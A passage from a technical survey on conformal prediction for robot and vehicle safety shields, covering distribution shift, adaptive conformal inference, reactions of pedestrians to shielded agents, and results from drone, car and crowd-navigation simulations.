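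By Markov's inequality, if the average excess is at most α, the probability that the excess is larger than α/γ is at most γ. Requiring B̂ to be at least λ + α/γ therefore makes the next state safe with probability at least 1 − γ.

For α = 0.01 and a failure probability of γ = 1%, the extra margin α/γ is 1. If nobody is moving, B equals h, so the squared distance must be at least 2 m², and the distance at least 1.41 m, before adding λ. Gonzales and colleagues include this extra margin in their theorem, but the constraint they describe for the running robot uses only λ.

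The guarantee covers a single time step, and only if the current state is safe. Over the 80 steps of a run, a 1% chance of failure at each step guarantees only a 20% chance of staying safe throughout, or 45% if the failures are independent. Dividing the allowed 1% chance of failure among the 80 steps would restore a 99% guarantee for the whole run, but with α unchanged, the extra margin would grow from 1 to 80. A robot and a pedestrian standing still would then have to be at least 9 m apart. A smaller α would reduce this margin but increase λ.

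Gonzales and colleagues tested shields in 500 runs through crowds simulated by a model trained on real pedestrians, and in 100 head-on encounters with a simulated person who randomly passed on the left or right. In the crowds, a robot whose shield ignored uncertainty about people collided in 38.8% of runs. With a fixed margin λ, the collision rate fell to 10.2%, but the robot reached its goal in only 31.6% of runs. When a neural network adjusted λ to the situation, the robot collided in 3.0% of runs and reached its goal in 84.8%. In the head-on encounters, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but the robot reached its goal only 14% of the time, compared with 78% with the adjusted margin.

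The adjusted margin was the best compromise, but it did not achieve the intended 99% safety. In the crowds, the rate of safety violations was 53.2%, counting times when the robot came too close without colliding. Gonzales and colleagues attribute the shortfall to errors in the network that estimates λ, and say that they cannot fully guarantee safety in practice. Even without those errors, a guarantee for one step at a time would not have ruled out frequent violations over a whole run.

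Calibrating a safety value also makes the third premise harder to satisfy. If people ignore the robot, the errors in their forecast positions are the same whatever the robot does. The error in B can still change with the robot's behavior, because B also depends on the robot's position and action. If the robot keeps farther away or approaches from a different angle, the errors in B will differ even if every pedestrian walks as before.

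Gonzales and colleagues collected their calibration data with a robot that knew the simulated person's next move when it chose its actions. The robot they then tested had to predict that move and kept an extra margin, so it would have met people at different distances and speeds than the calibration robot did. Recalibrating with the new shield in control would give a new λ, which would change the robot's behaviour again.

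## When behaviour changes for outside reasons

The assumption that people behave as they did in the calibration data can fail even if the shielded agent has no influence on them. Such an external shift may occur when a car moves to a city where people cross more boldly, or when winter brings dark afternoons and icy pavements. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Validation* that some shift is inevitable. They cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks by following the original procedures, and found that accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

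Coverage can fall even if nobody changes how they walk. In the earlier example, a region covered 93% of pedestrians by day and 63% at night, which gave 90% overall because only one in ten crossed at night. If half cross at night in winter, coverage drops to 78%. Coverage can also rise. On a daytime-only route it would be 93%, so the region would be slightly larger than necessary.

Statisticians have proposed four main remedies, which differ in what the designer has to know about the shift.

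| Remedy | What must hold | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the calibration data | Only the mix of situations changes, by a known amount | The stated coverage for the next case |
| Give recent data more weight | Recent cases resemble the next one | The stated coverage minus a limited loss |
| Enlarge the region | The shift is no larger than the designer assumed | Approximately the stated coverage for the next case |
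| Adjust the region after each hit or miss | The system sees what each agent really did | The stated coverage on average over a long run |

### Reweighting the calibration data

If only the mix of situations changes, the old recordings are still useful, but in the wrong proportions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects this by weighting each recording by the probability of its situation in the new setting divided by the probability of that situation in the old one. The radius is then a weighted quantile of the scores. The new case is also weighted, and its score is treated as infinite because its true score is still unknown.

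Suppose the designers have 100 recordings, 90 by day and 10 at night, and expect half of the new pedestrians to cross at night. Each day recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night recording gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. For a new pedestrian at night, the total weight is 105, including 5 for the new case. A 90% region can leave out at most 10.5 of this weight, and the new case takes 5 of that, leaving 5.5. The radius can therefore exclude only one of the ten night recordings.

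This correction reduces the effective number of recordings from 100 to 36, according to the common rule of thumb (Σw)²/Σw², which Tibshirani and colleagues use. The new pedestrian's own weight is 4.8% of the total, so no finite region can have more than 95.2% coverage at night.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a shift by resampling the test cases. Regions with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more between splits because the effective sample was smaller.

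Their weights were exactly right because they had created the shift themselves. A car's designers would have to estimate the weights from situations recorded in the new city. They would need many recordings, but they would not need to know how each pedestrian then moved. Cauchois and colleagues point out that the estimate is difficult when many variables describe a situation. The method also only reweights the calibration data, so it cannot handle situations that never occur there, such as pedestrians in snow if nobody recorded any.

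Even with perfect weights, the guarantee holds only if people in the same recorded situation behave as they did before. If pedestrians in the new city are more willing to step out in front of a car, weighting by time of day will not help. Cauchois and colleagues doubt that real shifts usually leave behaviour within each situation unchanged, especially when important factors are missing from the data.

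The guarantee is also marginal, so an unlucky calibration set may give less coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) examines this problem and gives an example in which the weight is about 21 for a rare group and 0.99 for everyone else. With bounds based on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as if it were 21 times smaller. By the rule of thumb above, the effective loss of data is only about 10% to 25%, so these bounds can require far more data than the shift seems to justify.

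### Giving recent data more weight

Designers who cannot say how the situations have changed may still believe that last week's pedestrians resemble today's more closely than last year's do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea by giving each recording a weight between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and proves a limit on how much coverage can be lost if exchangeability fails.

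The limit depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For independent recordings,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution behind recording i and the one behind the new case. The weights w̃ᵢ are scaled so that they add up to 1 together with the new case's share.

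The proof uses a hypothetical swap between the new case and one of the recordings. If the swap would hardly change the distribution of the scores, the new score is almost as likely to take one place in the ranking as the other, and little coverage is lost. Only changes in the scores can reduce coverage, so none is lost if people in the new city dress differently but the forecaster's errors stay the same.

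The limit can be very loose. When the share of night crossings rises from 10% to 50%, the total variation distance is 0.4. With 99 equally weighted recordings, a slightly sharper version of the formula guarantees only about 27% coverage, although actual coverage in the example was 78%. Barber and colleagues also note that the loss is subtracted from coverage, which matters most when the allowed failure rate is low. A loss of two percentage points raises a 10% failure rate to 12%, but triples a 1% rate.

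Giving older recordings less weight improves the guarantee. Suppose each recording counts 99% as much as the one after it. If behaviour changed abruptly k recordings ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ. This limit is still 37 percentage points after 100 new recordings, and it falls below one point after 459.

Faster forgetting shortens the wait but leaves less data to support high coverage. With these weights, the new case always keeps at least 1% of the total, so any coverage above 99% requires an infinite region. A designer who wants 99.9% needs a factor of at least 0.999, and then about 4,600 recordings after the change to reduce the limit to one percentage point.

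Barber and colleagues tried the 0.99 factor on two and a half years of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values and the weighted version 89.0%. When they shuffled the same data, which removes any drift, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so drift caused the shortfall. When they also fitted the forecasting model mainly to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary method's, so a better forecast can make up for some of the extra caution.

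Electricity demand drifts gradually, but a car can be moved to a new city overnight. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the old data.

### Regions for every nearby distribution

Designers can also prepare for a shift by making the region large enough for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. Cauchois and colleagues show that, for a broad family of distances, the radius needed for the worst of these distributions is easy to compute because it is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, at a higher level than 1 − α.

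One such distance, D, is the average of (r − 1)² over the calibration population, where r is the new probability of a case divided by the old one. A region that covers a share β of the calibration population covers at least

β − √(Dβ(1 − β))

of any population within that distance. The change from 10% to 50% night crossings has D = 1.78. To guarantee 90% coverage against every shift of this size, the designers have to use the radius that covers 99.5% of the calibration population. This takes about 200 recordings, and if the forecast errors are Gaussian in both horizontal directions, it makes the radius about half as large again.

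In return, the designers need to know only D, not which situations will become more common or whether behaviour within them will change. If the true shift is twice as large as they assumed, the guaranteed coverage falls to 86%. Cauchois and colleagues give a method for estimating a plausible size from variation within the existing data, but they call it heuristic.

D is also infinite if the new population makes movements that never occur in the old one, so no finite allowance covers a new kind of behaviour. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei et al., 2025) uses a distance that can include some of these movements. It allows every case to change slightly and a share ρ of cases to change completely. As *When Environments Shift* explains, the designer raises the quantile level from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ and then adds a fixed margin ε, the most that a slight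 change can add to a score.

For example, suppose any forecast error in the new city may be up to 0.2 m larger, and 3% of pedestrians may do anything. A 90% region then needs the radius that covers 93% of the calibration population, plus 0.2 m. The region can be finite only if the unpredictable share is smaller than the allowed failure rate. If a shield may fail only 1% of the time and 1% of people may do anything, the region has to be infinite, and the shield must again assume worst-case behaviour.

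### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the shift in advance. Their method forecasts, observes what happens, and then adjusts the next region. It keeps a working failure level αₜ, which may differ from the target α, and sets the radius to the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores. After each step it updates the level:

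αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the true behaviour fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 5% target, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.95γ, which makes the next region larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.05γ, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns the whole space as the region, so the next observation cannot be a miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the region is empty, so the next observation must be a miss and αₜ falls. Each update changes αₜ by less than γ, so it goes less than γ below 0 or above 1 before turning back.

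Second, adding up all the updates from step 1 to step T gives

average error − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (γT)

The numerator is limited because both levels lie in a fixed range, while the denominator grows with time. The gap between the average error and the target, in either direction, is therefore at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of behaviour, even one chosen by an opponent, because it depends only on how the method counts its misses. A system that ignored its forecasts and repeatedly output the whole space 19 times, then an empty region once, would also miss exactly 5% of the time. Whether the regions are useful depends on the forecasts and the scores, which the theorem does not cover.

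### How long the average takes

The guarantee takes a long time to become meaningful if the step size is small. With the starting level of 0.05 and step size of 0.0008 that Sheng and colleagues used, the bound on the gap is about 1,190/T after T time steps. After 100 steps, the bound is 11.9, or 1,190 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point takes about 119,000 steps, or 3.3 hours at ten steps per second.

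Most of this delay concerns regions that are too large, but only an excess of misses matters for safety. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a tighter limit on that excess, (α₁ + γ)/(γT). This limit also follows from the equation above, because α_T₊₁ cannot be lower than −γ. The table compares the published step size with a larger one, for a target and starting level of 5%.

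| | γ = 0.0008 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gap in either direction | 1,188.5/T | 20/T |
| Steps until this is one percentage point | 118,850 | 2,000 |
| Limit on excess misses | 63.5/T | 2/T |
| Steps until this is one percentage point | 6,350 | 200 |
| Region after one miss, using the last 30 errors | Radius equals the largest recent error | Whole space for 12 steps |

The last row shows the drawback of a large step size. With 30 recent errors, as in the worked example by Sheng and colleagues, the region is finite only if αₜ is at least 1/31, or 3.2%. At γ = 0.05, a single miss lowers αₜ from 5% to 0.25%, and it takes 12 hits to bring it back above 3.2%. For those 12 steps the region covers everything, so a shield that must avoid it has no acceptable action.

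At γ = 0.0008, this would happen only after 24 misses in a row had lowered the level. Until then, the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors, and it would take 363 hits in a row to make it the second largest. Over a short run, the region therefore adapts because new errors replace old ones in the window, while the update that gives the method its guarantee has almost no effect.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 with a 90% coverage target. They tested the method on real shifts, though not on moving agents. When predicting daily stock-price volatility, a fixed-level method's coverage moved far from 90%, for example with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage strayed from 90% no more than it would have if misses were independent and random. It did equally well in predicting votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered from east to west,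 whereas the fixed-level method's coverage fell sharply whenever the time zone changed.

These results are averages over 500 trading days or 300 counties. A car that updates its forecasts ten times a second makes 300 updates in 30 seconds, so an average over that many could hide a full second in which every region was wrong.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports that the original method is highly sensitive to its step size. Later methods try to avoid choosing a single one. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2024) prove that, over every time interval of a given length, their newer procedure does nearly as well as a good step size chosen in hindsight. This prevents old data from dominating, but it still doesn't guarantee coverage at each moment.

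### Misses in the dangerous seconds

A long-run average miss rate allows all the misses to occur together. Suppose a car forecasts a pedestrian's position 1.5 seconds ahead, ten times a second. At each step it scores the forecast it made 1.5 seconds earlier, as Dixit and colleagues do, because it can't measure the error sooner. The radius is the largest of the last 30 errors.

The pedestrian stands 2 m from the lane for 19 seconds, and the forecaster correctly predicts no movement. All the recent errors are zero, and so is the radius. Then the pedestrian sets off towards the lane at 2 m/s. After 0.1 s they are 0.2 m from the forecast position, which is a miss. The radius grows to 0.2 m, but by the next step the error is 0.4 m. Each error exceeds the one before it, so the car records ten misses during the 1 s the pedestrian takes to reach the lane.

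Over the 20 seconds, ten of the 200 regions missed, which is the intended error rate of 5%, but all ten misses fell in the only second when the car needed the forecast. The quiet period made matters worse by shrinking the region. A larger step size could widen the region after the first miss, but perhaps too late for the car to stop.

Gibbs and Candès state that their long-run result gives no guarantee about coverage at a single time step. They prove a second theorem that does, assuming that the environment switches between states with fixed probabilities and the method has run long enough to settle down. The deviation from the target then depends on how quickly the ideal failure level changes. If that level changes by an average of 0.01 percentage points per step, the best step size is about 0.014. Even in the ideal case, where the scores' distribution is known in every state, the theorem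 still allows a typical (root-mean-square) deviation of 12 percentage points.

This is of little use to a shield with a target of 5%. The theorem also averages over the states of the environment, so it can hold even if most regions miss in one rare state, such as a child running after a ball.

### A drone and a frisbee

Dixit and colleagues put adaptive regions into a planner for a simulated drone that has to dodge a frisbee. The planner updates 20 times a second and looks ten steps ahead. A simple linear model forecasts the frisbee's curved path, so the size of the errors changes during the flight. To avoid depending on one step size, the system runs ten in parallel, from 0.0008 to 0.13, and gives more weight to those that have recently provided the best coverage.

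When the method gives an infinite region, the planner instead uses the largest error that the obstacle's physical limits allow. The proof still holds if those limits are correct, because the region then contains every possible movement. Like the confidence-based shields, the adaptive planner therefore moves between a learned assumption and the worst-case one, but it reacts to forecast errors instead of updating a belief.

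They ran 1,000 simulations for each failure level and compared the method with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling past errors, and an extended Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that treats errors as Gaussian. A run counted as feasible if the planner found a solution, and the success rate covers only feasible runs.

| | Adaptive regions | Bootstrap | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
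| Feasible runs, 2.5% failure level | 83.8% | 87.4% | 97.1% |
| Successful when feasible | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.91 | 14.2 | 5.27 |
| Feasible runs, 5% failure level | 80.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Successful when feasible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average closest distance | 2.74 | 4.97 | 4.25 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that their adaptive planner avoided the frisbee without keeping the drone as far away as the other methods did. But it failed to find a feasible plan in 16% to 19% of runs, compared with about 3% for the Kalman filter. At the 2.5% level, 83% of the adaptive planner's runs were both feasible and successful, compared with 97% for the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in the size of the prediction regions when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

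The safety theorem also doesn't cover those runs, because it assumes that the planner always finds a solution. Dixit and colleagues wanted to keep the drone safe with a chosen probability at every time step, but the theorem guarantees that probability only on average over time.

In a separate demonstration with a simulated double pendulum, the target error was 10%, but only 0.9% to 2.4% of the one-step regions missed, so the regions were larger than necessary. The theorem allows this in a short run because the limit on overly large regions is the slowest to tighten.

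### An adaptive threshold for a learned shield

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the same update to the shield's own safety check. The shield uses a neural network to estimate the safety value V from camera images. A simple version overrides the task controller whenever the estimated value of the controller's next action falls below a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is unreliable in conditions that were rare in training, because the network may overestimate safety there.

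The adaptive version compares each estimate with a new one made after the next image arrives and records how much too high the first was. It adds a quantile of these overestimates to the threshold. After a series of unexpectedly large overestimates, the threshold becomes infinite and the shield switches to its learned safe policy.

Huriot and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The network had learned from a car with constant speed and exact steering. In the tests, the speed varied randomly between zero and twice its normal value, or the steering was similarly erratic, or both. The target error was 20% and the step size 0.05. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value fell below the fixed threshold.

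| Condition | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Overrides, fixed | Overrides, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Erratic speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Erratic steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive shield had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, but it also intervened more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from general caution, which a higher fixed threshold might also have provided. The guarantee accounts for little of the result, because it would allow a long-run error rate of 20%, or about 120 bad steps in 600.

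A second test, in which a simulated car drove among fixed and movable obstacles, gives better evidence that adapting helps. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the shield with a fixed threshold averaged 140 unsafe steps and 435 overrides. The adaptive shield, with a target error of 30%, averaged 40 unsafe steps and 420 overrides, so its improvement did not come from intervening more often. Both shields severely limited the car, which reached its goal about once per run, compared with six times without a shield.

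Both tests classified steps as unsafe using the same network whose errors caused the problem. The theorem has the same limitation, since it bounds how often the learned value falls below its predicted range. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. If the network rates a dangerous state as safe both before and after the action, the two estimates agree and the threshold does not change. The first test changed the car's own motion, so it shows how the shield handles a faulty vehicle rather than unfamiliar pedestrians.

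## When other agents react to the shielded agent

A pedestrian's behaviour can also change because the car's does. Suppose a fleet of cars with a cautious shield stops for anyone near the kerb. After a few weeks, people learn that they can step out in front of these cars without waiting. More people then step out in new recordings, so the designers need a larger prediction region to cover 90% of them. The larger region makes the cars stop for people even farther from the lane, which encourages more people to step out. This can happen even if nobody is trying to exploit the cars.

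This is a reaction-induced shift, in which a change in how the shielded agent acts changes how others behave. It can also happen within a single encounter, such as when a pedestrian sees a car slow down and decides to cross. The size of the region affects how the car drives, which affects how people walk, which determines how large the region should have been. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

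A region remains valid when pedestrians react to the car if the designers recorded them around a car that already drove exactly as the shielded car will. The recordings then include the reactions, and the rank argument works as before. The argument can fail when the car's driving changes between the recording and the use. Installing a newly calibrated region changes the driving, so the first calibration almost always has this problem. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with a new case in which the car accelerates.

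### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists studied this problem long before roboticists did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, scholars including Franco Modigliani replied that a forecast can account for its own effect. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will match the outcome it causes.

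Machine-learning researchers call this effect performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a predictive model. The shift can make a forecast wrong or make it come true. A forecast that a road will be clear may attract enough drivers to block it. The cautious fleet's forecast is self-fulfilling, because a car that predicts people will step out stops for them, and they then step out. The same mathematics applies even though pedestrians see only the resulting driving and never the forecast.

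Perdomo and colleagues analysed the obvious response of repeatedly refitting the model to the data that the last model produced. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same model again. For a shield, a stable model would be a radius that still has the intended coverage after people have reacted to it.

### Why fresh data are not enough

Suppose the designers first record pedestrians around a car that treats its forecasts as exact, and find that a radius of 0.7 m covers 90% of them. When the car starts using this radius, it gives way more often and people become bolder. If each metre of radius in use adds half a metre to the radius needed, the car now needs 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 m. The designers collect new data and install 1.05 m, but people react again and the radius needed rises to 1.23 m.

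The radius approaches 1.4 m, where the radius in use equals the radius needed, but every version before that is too small. If the forecast errors are Gaussian in both horizontal directions, the first three versions cover 64%, 82% and 87% of pedestrians instead of 90%. If pedestrians react more strongly, so that each metre of radius in use adds 1.2 m to the radius needed, the radius grows from 0.7 m to 1.54, 2.55 and 3.76 m, and keeps growing until the car stops for everyone.

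In either case, larger samples would give a more precise estimate of how people reacted to the last version, but they would not help the designers predict how people will react to the next one.

In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) tested recalibration with fresh data alone, using teams of cooperating robots instead of people. In one simulation, three ground robots and three drones kept formation while avoiding obstacles, with safety margins for errors in their predicted accelerations. After every 300 missions, the system recalibrated the margins using the 278th smallest score, which would cover about 92% of new missions if nothing changed, compared with a target of 90%.

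A version that simply recalibrated on the new missions fell below the coverage target after its first update, and fewer of its robots avoided collisions. This was probably because smaller margins brought the robots closer to the obstacles, which caused an extra disturbance in the simulation. A version that calibrated only once did much worse, so fresh data helped. A third version added an allowance for the effect of each update and kept its coverage above 90%.

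### Searching for a fixed point

Binny and Dixit apply the idea of performative stability to prediction regions. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Deploy the planner with the current radii, one for each look-ahead time. In the first round they are all zero.
2. Collect recordings of new runs.
3. Recalibrate the radii on these recordings.
4. Smooth the change by setting the radii to (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where q stands for the old radii, q̂ for the newly calibrated ones, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.
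5. Repeat until the newly calibrated radii are almost the same as those in use.

The aim is to reach a fixed point, where calibrating on data recorded with the current radii gives the same radii. The next run then comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the usual guarantee applies, though it does not apply in earlier rounds.

Whether the process converges depends on two sensitivities. L_MPC limits how much everyone's paths can change per unit change in the radii (MPC stands for model predictive control, the type of planner). L_CP limits how much the calibrated radii can change per unit change in the paths. Binny and Dixit measure changes in the paths by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move the paths in one distribution to turn it into the other.

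If L_MPC × L_CP is below 1, each round multiplies the remaining differences by at most that product. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the process then converges to a single fixed point from any start. With a product of 0.5, a 1 m gap shrinks to less than 1 cm in seven rounds.

This theorem describes the process without smoothing. Smoothing can make some other cases converge too. If the radius needed changes by s metres for each metre of change in the radius in use, smoothing changes the factor that multiplies the radius's error at each update from s to 1 − γ(1 − s). Suppose people become much more predictable when the car keeps its distance, so that s = −1.2. Without smoothing, the radius alternates between too large and too small, and the error grows. With γ = 0.5 the factor is −0.1, and the radius settles quickly. But if s = 1.2, as in the stronger reaction above, the factor is 1 + 0.2γ.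 This is above 1 for every positive γ, so smoothing only slows the growth.

### Results with two and three vehicles

Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that started on a circle and had to reach roughly opposite points without colliding. They compared a single calibration on 1,000 runs with two iterated versions that used 250 runs in each of four rounds. One of the iterated versions also retrained the forecaster every round. A run succeeded if the shielded vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

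| Vehicles and target miss rate | Method | Misses | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 15% | No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Two, 15% | One calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Two, 15% | Iterated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two, 15% | Iterated, forecaster retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three, 10% | No regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, 10% | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
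| Three, 10% | Iterated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, 10% | Iterated, forecaster retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, the single calibration was much too cautious. It caused no collisions, and every unsuccessful run failed because the vehicle did not arrive in time. With three vehicles, the same procedure was much too optimistic and missed four times as often as intended. Designers therefore cannot correct for reactions just by adding a margin, because they may not know whether the first regions are too small or too large.

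The other vehicles' deviations from their reference paths suggest why the error changed direction. In the two-vehicle test, the other vehicle's average deviation fell from 0.12 to 0.08 once the shielded vehicle kept its distance, which probably made the other vehicle easier to predict. In the three-vehicle test, the others' deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.72. But all three vehicles started using prediction regions at once in that test, while only the shielded vehicle did in the first, so part of the change with three vehicles came from the others' new planners rather than from reactions to the shielded vehicle.

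With three vehicles, recalibration alone lowered the miss rate to just above the target, but the vehicles were no more successful and their average journey time rose from 11.0 to 13.3 seconds. Success improved only when the forecaster also learned from the new behaviour.

The intermediate rounds were also risky. With two vehicles and no retraining, the collision rate was 42.5% before the first calibration, then 0%, 6.5%, 2.5% and 0.5% in the next four rounds. Such rates are acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. The process may also never reach the fixed point at which the guarantee applies. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues adjust the region before each update so that a guarantee holds every time, without relying on convergence.

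When Binny and Dixit ran the three-vehicle version that omits retraining past its stopping point, the radii started to change again, oscillating by growing amounts, especially with little smoothing. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point is unstable. The contraction condition cannot have held, because if it had, the radii would have converged to the fixed point from any start. The process had still met the stopping rule after four rounds, so a small change between two rounds does not prove that the process has settled.

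### When the plan flips

Binny and Dixit justify a finite L_MPC by assuming that the planner's cost function is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, and that its constraints vary smoothly, without abrupt switching. But driving often involves abrupt switching. For example, a car can either pass in front of a pedestrian or brake and let them go first, with no sensible plan in between.

Suppose the pedestrian standing 2 m from the lane is forecast to stay there. With a radius of 1.99 m, the region stops just short of the lane, so the car drives on and covers 15 m in the next 1.5 seconds. With a radius of 2.01 m, the car brakes and covers only 9.4 m, so a 2 cm change in the radius changes the car's position by 5.6 m.

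Such a jump can create two fixed points. Suppose that people wait when the car drives on, so a radius of 0.3 m covers 90% of them, but some step out when it brakes, so the radius has to be 2.5 m. If a car drives on with the smaller radius and brakes with the larger one, both radii are correctly calibrated. But with the larger radius the car stops for everyone, and designers who start there will never discover that the smaller one also works. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the general point that predictions can always be calibrated to the outcomes they influence, but that such predictions are not always desirable.

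Now suppose people react the other way round. They wait calmly for a braking car, but some hesitate or dash across when it drives on. The car then needs a radius of 0.3 m if it brakes and 2.5 m if it drives on, and there is no fixed point. Recalibration alternates between the two values. With strong smoothing, the radius hovers around 2 m, and whenever it drops below 2 m, the car drives on with a region that is too small.

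On a real street, pedestrians stand at many different distances, so the car's average position changes more gradually with the radius. If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 4 m, enlarging the radius by 2 cm changes the plan for only 0.5% of pedestrians and shifts the car's average position by 2.8 cm. That shift is still 1.4 times the change in the radius, before counting any reaction by the pedestrians, so the theorem would require L_CP to be below about 0.7.

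Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That is plausible if everyone's path changes slightly, but not if a few people change their minds. Suppose 90.5% of pedestrians wait and end up 0.5 m from their forecast positions, while 9.5% step out and end up 3 m away. A radius of 0.5 m covers 90%. If one more person in 100 steps out, the average error grows by 2.5 cm, but the 90% radius grows by 2.5 m, to 3 m, so L_CP is about 100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the process may still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

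*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the earlier theory of performative prediction doesn't cover strong reactions either, but it describes a 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo that holds however strong the reactions are. If a learning algorithm does nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight, a random mixture of all the models it has deployed is approximately stable. A shield based on this result would draw its radius at random for each run. The designers would have to deploy many versions among real people to find the mixture, and some radii in it could still miss too often even if the mixture as a whole were stable.

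### Simulating the reaction first

A robot with a good enough simulator can avoid experimenting on people. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot makes a plan, simulates how the crowd would respond, calibrates its radii on the simulated paths, and plans again, all before it acts. A penalty for changing the plan keeps the radii from oscillating.

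In 100 test runs with ten people, the regions contained a person's whole path over the next 1.25 seconds 93% of the time, compared with 85% for radii calibrated on simulated crowds without a robot and 91% for a version of adaptive conformal inference. The better coverage did not make the robot more successful. It reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs, compared with 99% for the radii calibrated without a robot. Even those radii exceeded the 75% coverage that the settings were meant to guarantee, so people's reactions to the robot in this test were too mild to break the guarantee.

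Huang and colleagues prove that, if the loop converges and the planner finds a solution, the planned path is safe with probability at least 1 − αNT, where N is the number of people and T is the number of forecast steps. With their values of α = 5%, N = 10 and T = 5, the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a 95% probability of safety with the same N and T would require an α of 0.1%.

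One round of simulation gave the same coverage as ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using the same model, ORCA, for people in both the robot's simulator and the test. They expect real people would require more rounds. But if the simulated people react differently from real ones, further rounds will only fit the radii more closely to the wrong reactions.

### Detecting a reaction on the road

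Prashar's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, enlarges a region only when something seems to have changed. The car compares each vehicle's position with its earlier forecasts and treats the vehicle as an outlier if the error exceeds a threshold. For an outlier, it widens the region to cover every distribution of errors within a certain distance of the calibration data, much like the method of Cauchois and colleagues.

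To choose that distance, the car would need a sample of forecast errors from drivers who are reacting to it, but it has observed only one path. Prashar therefore creates a sample by enlarging each calibration error R according to a formula:

R′ = R / (1 − a·exp(−d²/2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two vehicles, a sets the strength of the reaction, and h sets its range. With a = 0.5, errors double as the distance approaches zero and are about 7% larger at a distance of 2h.

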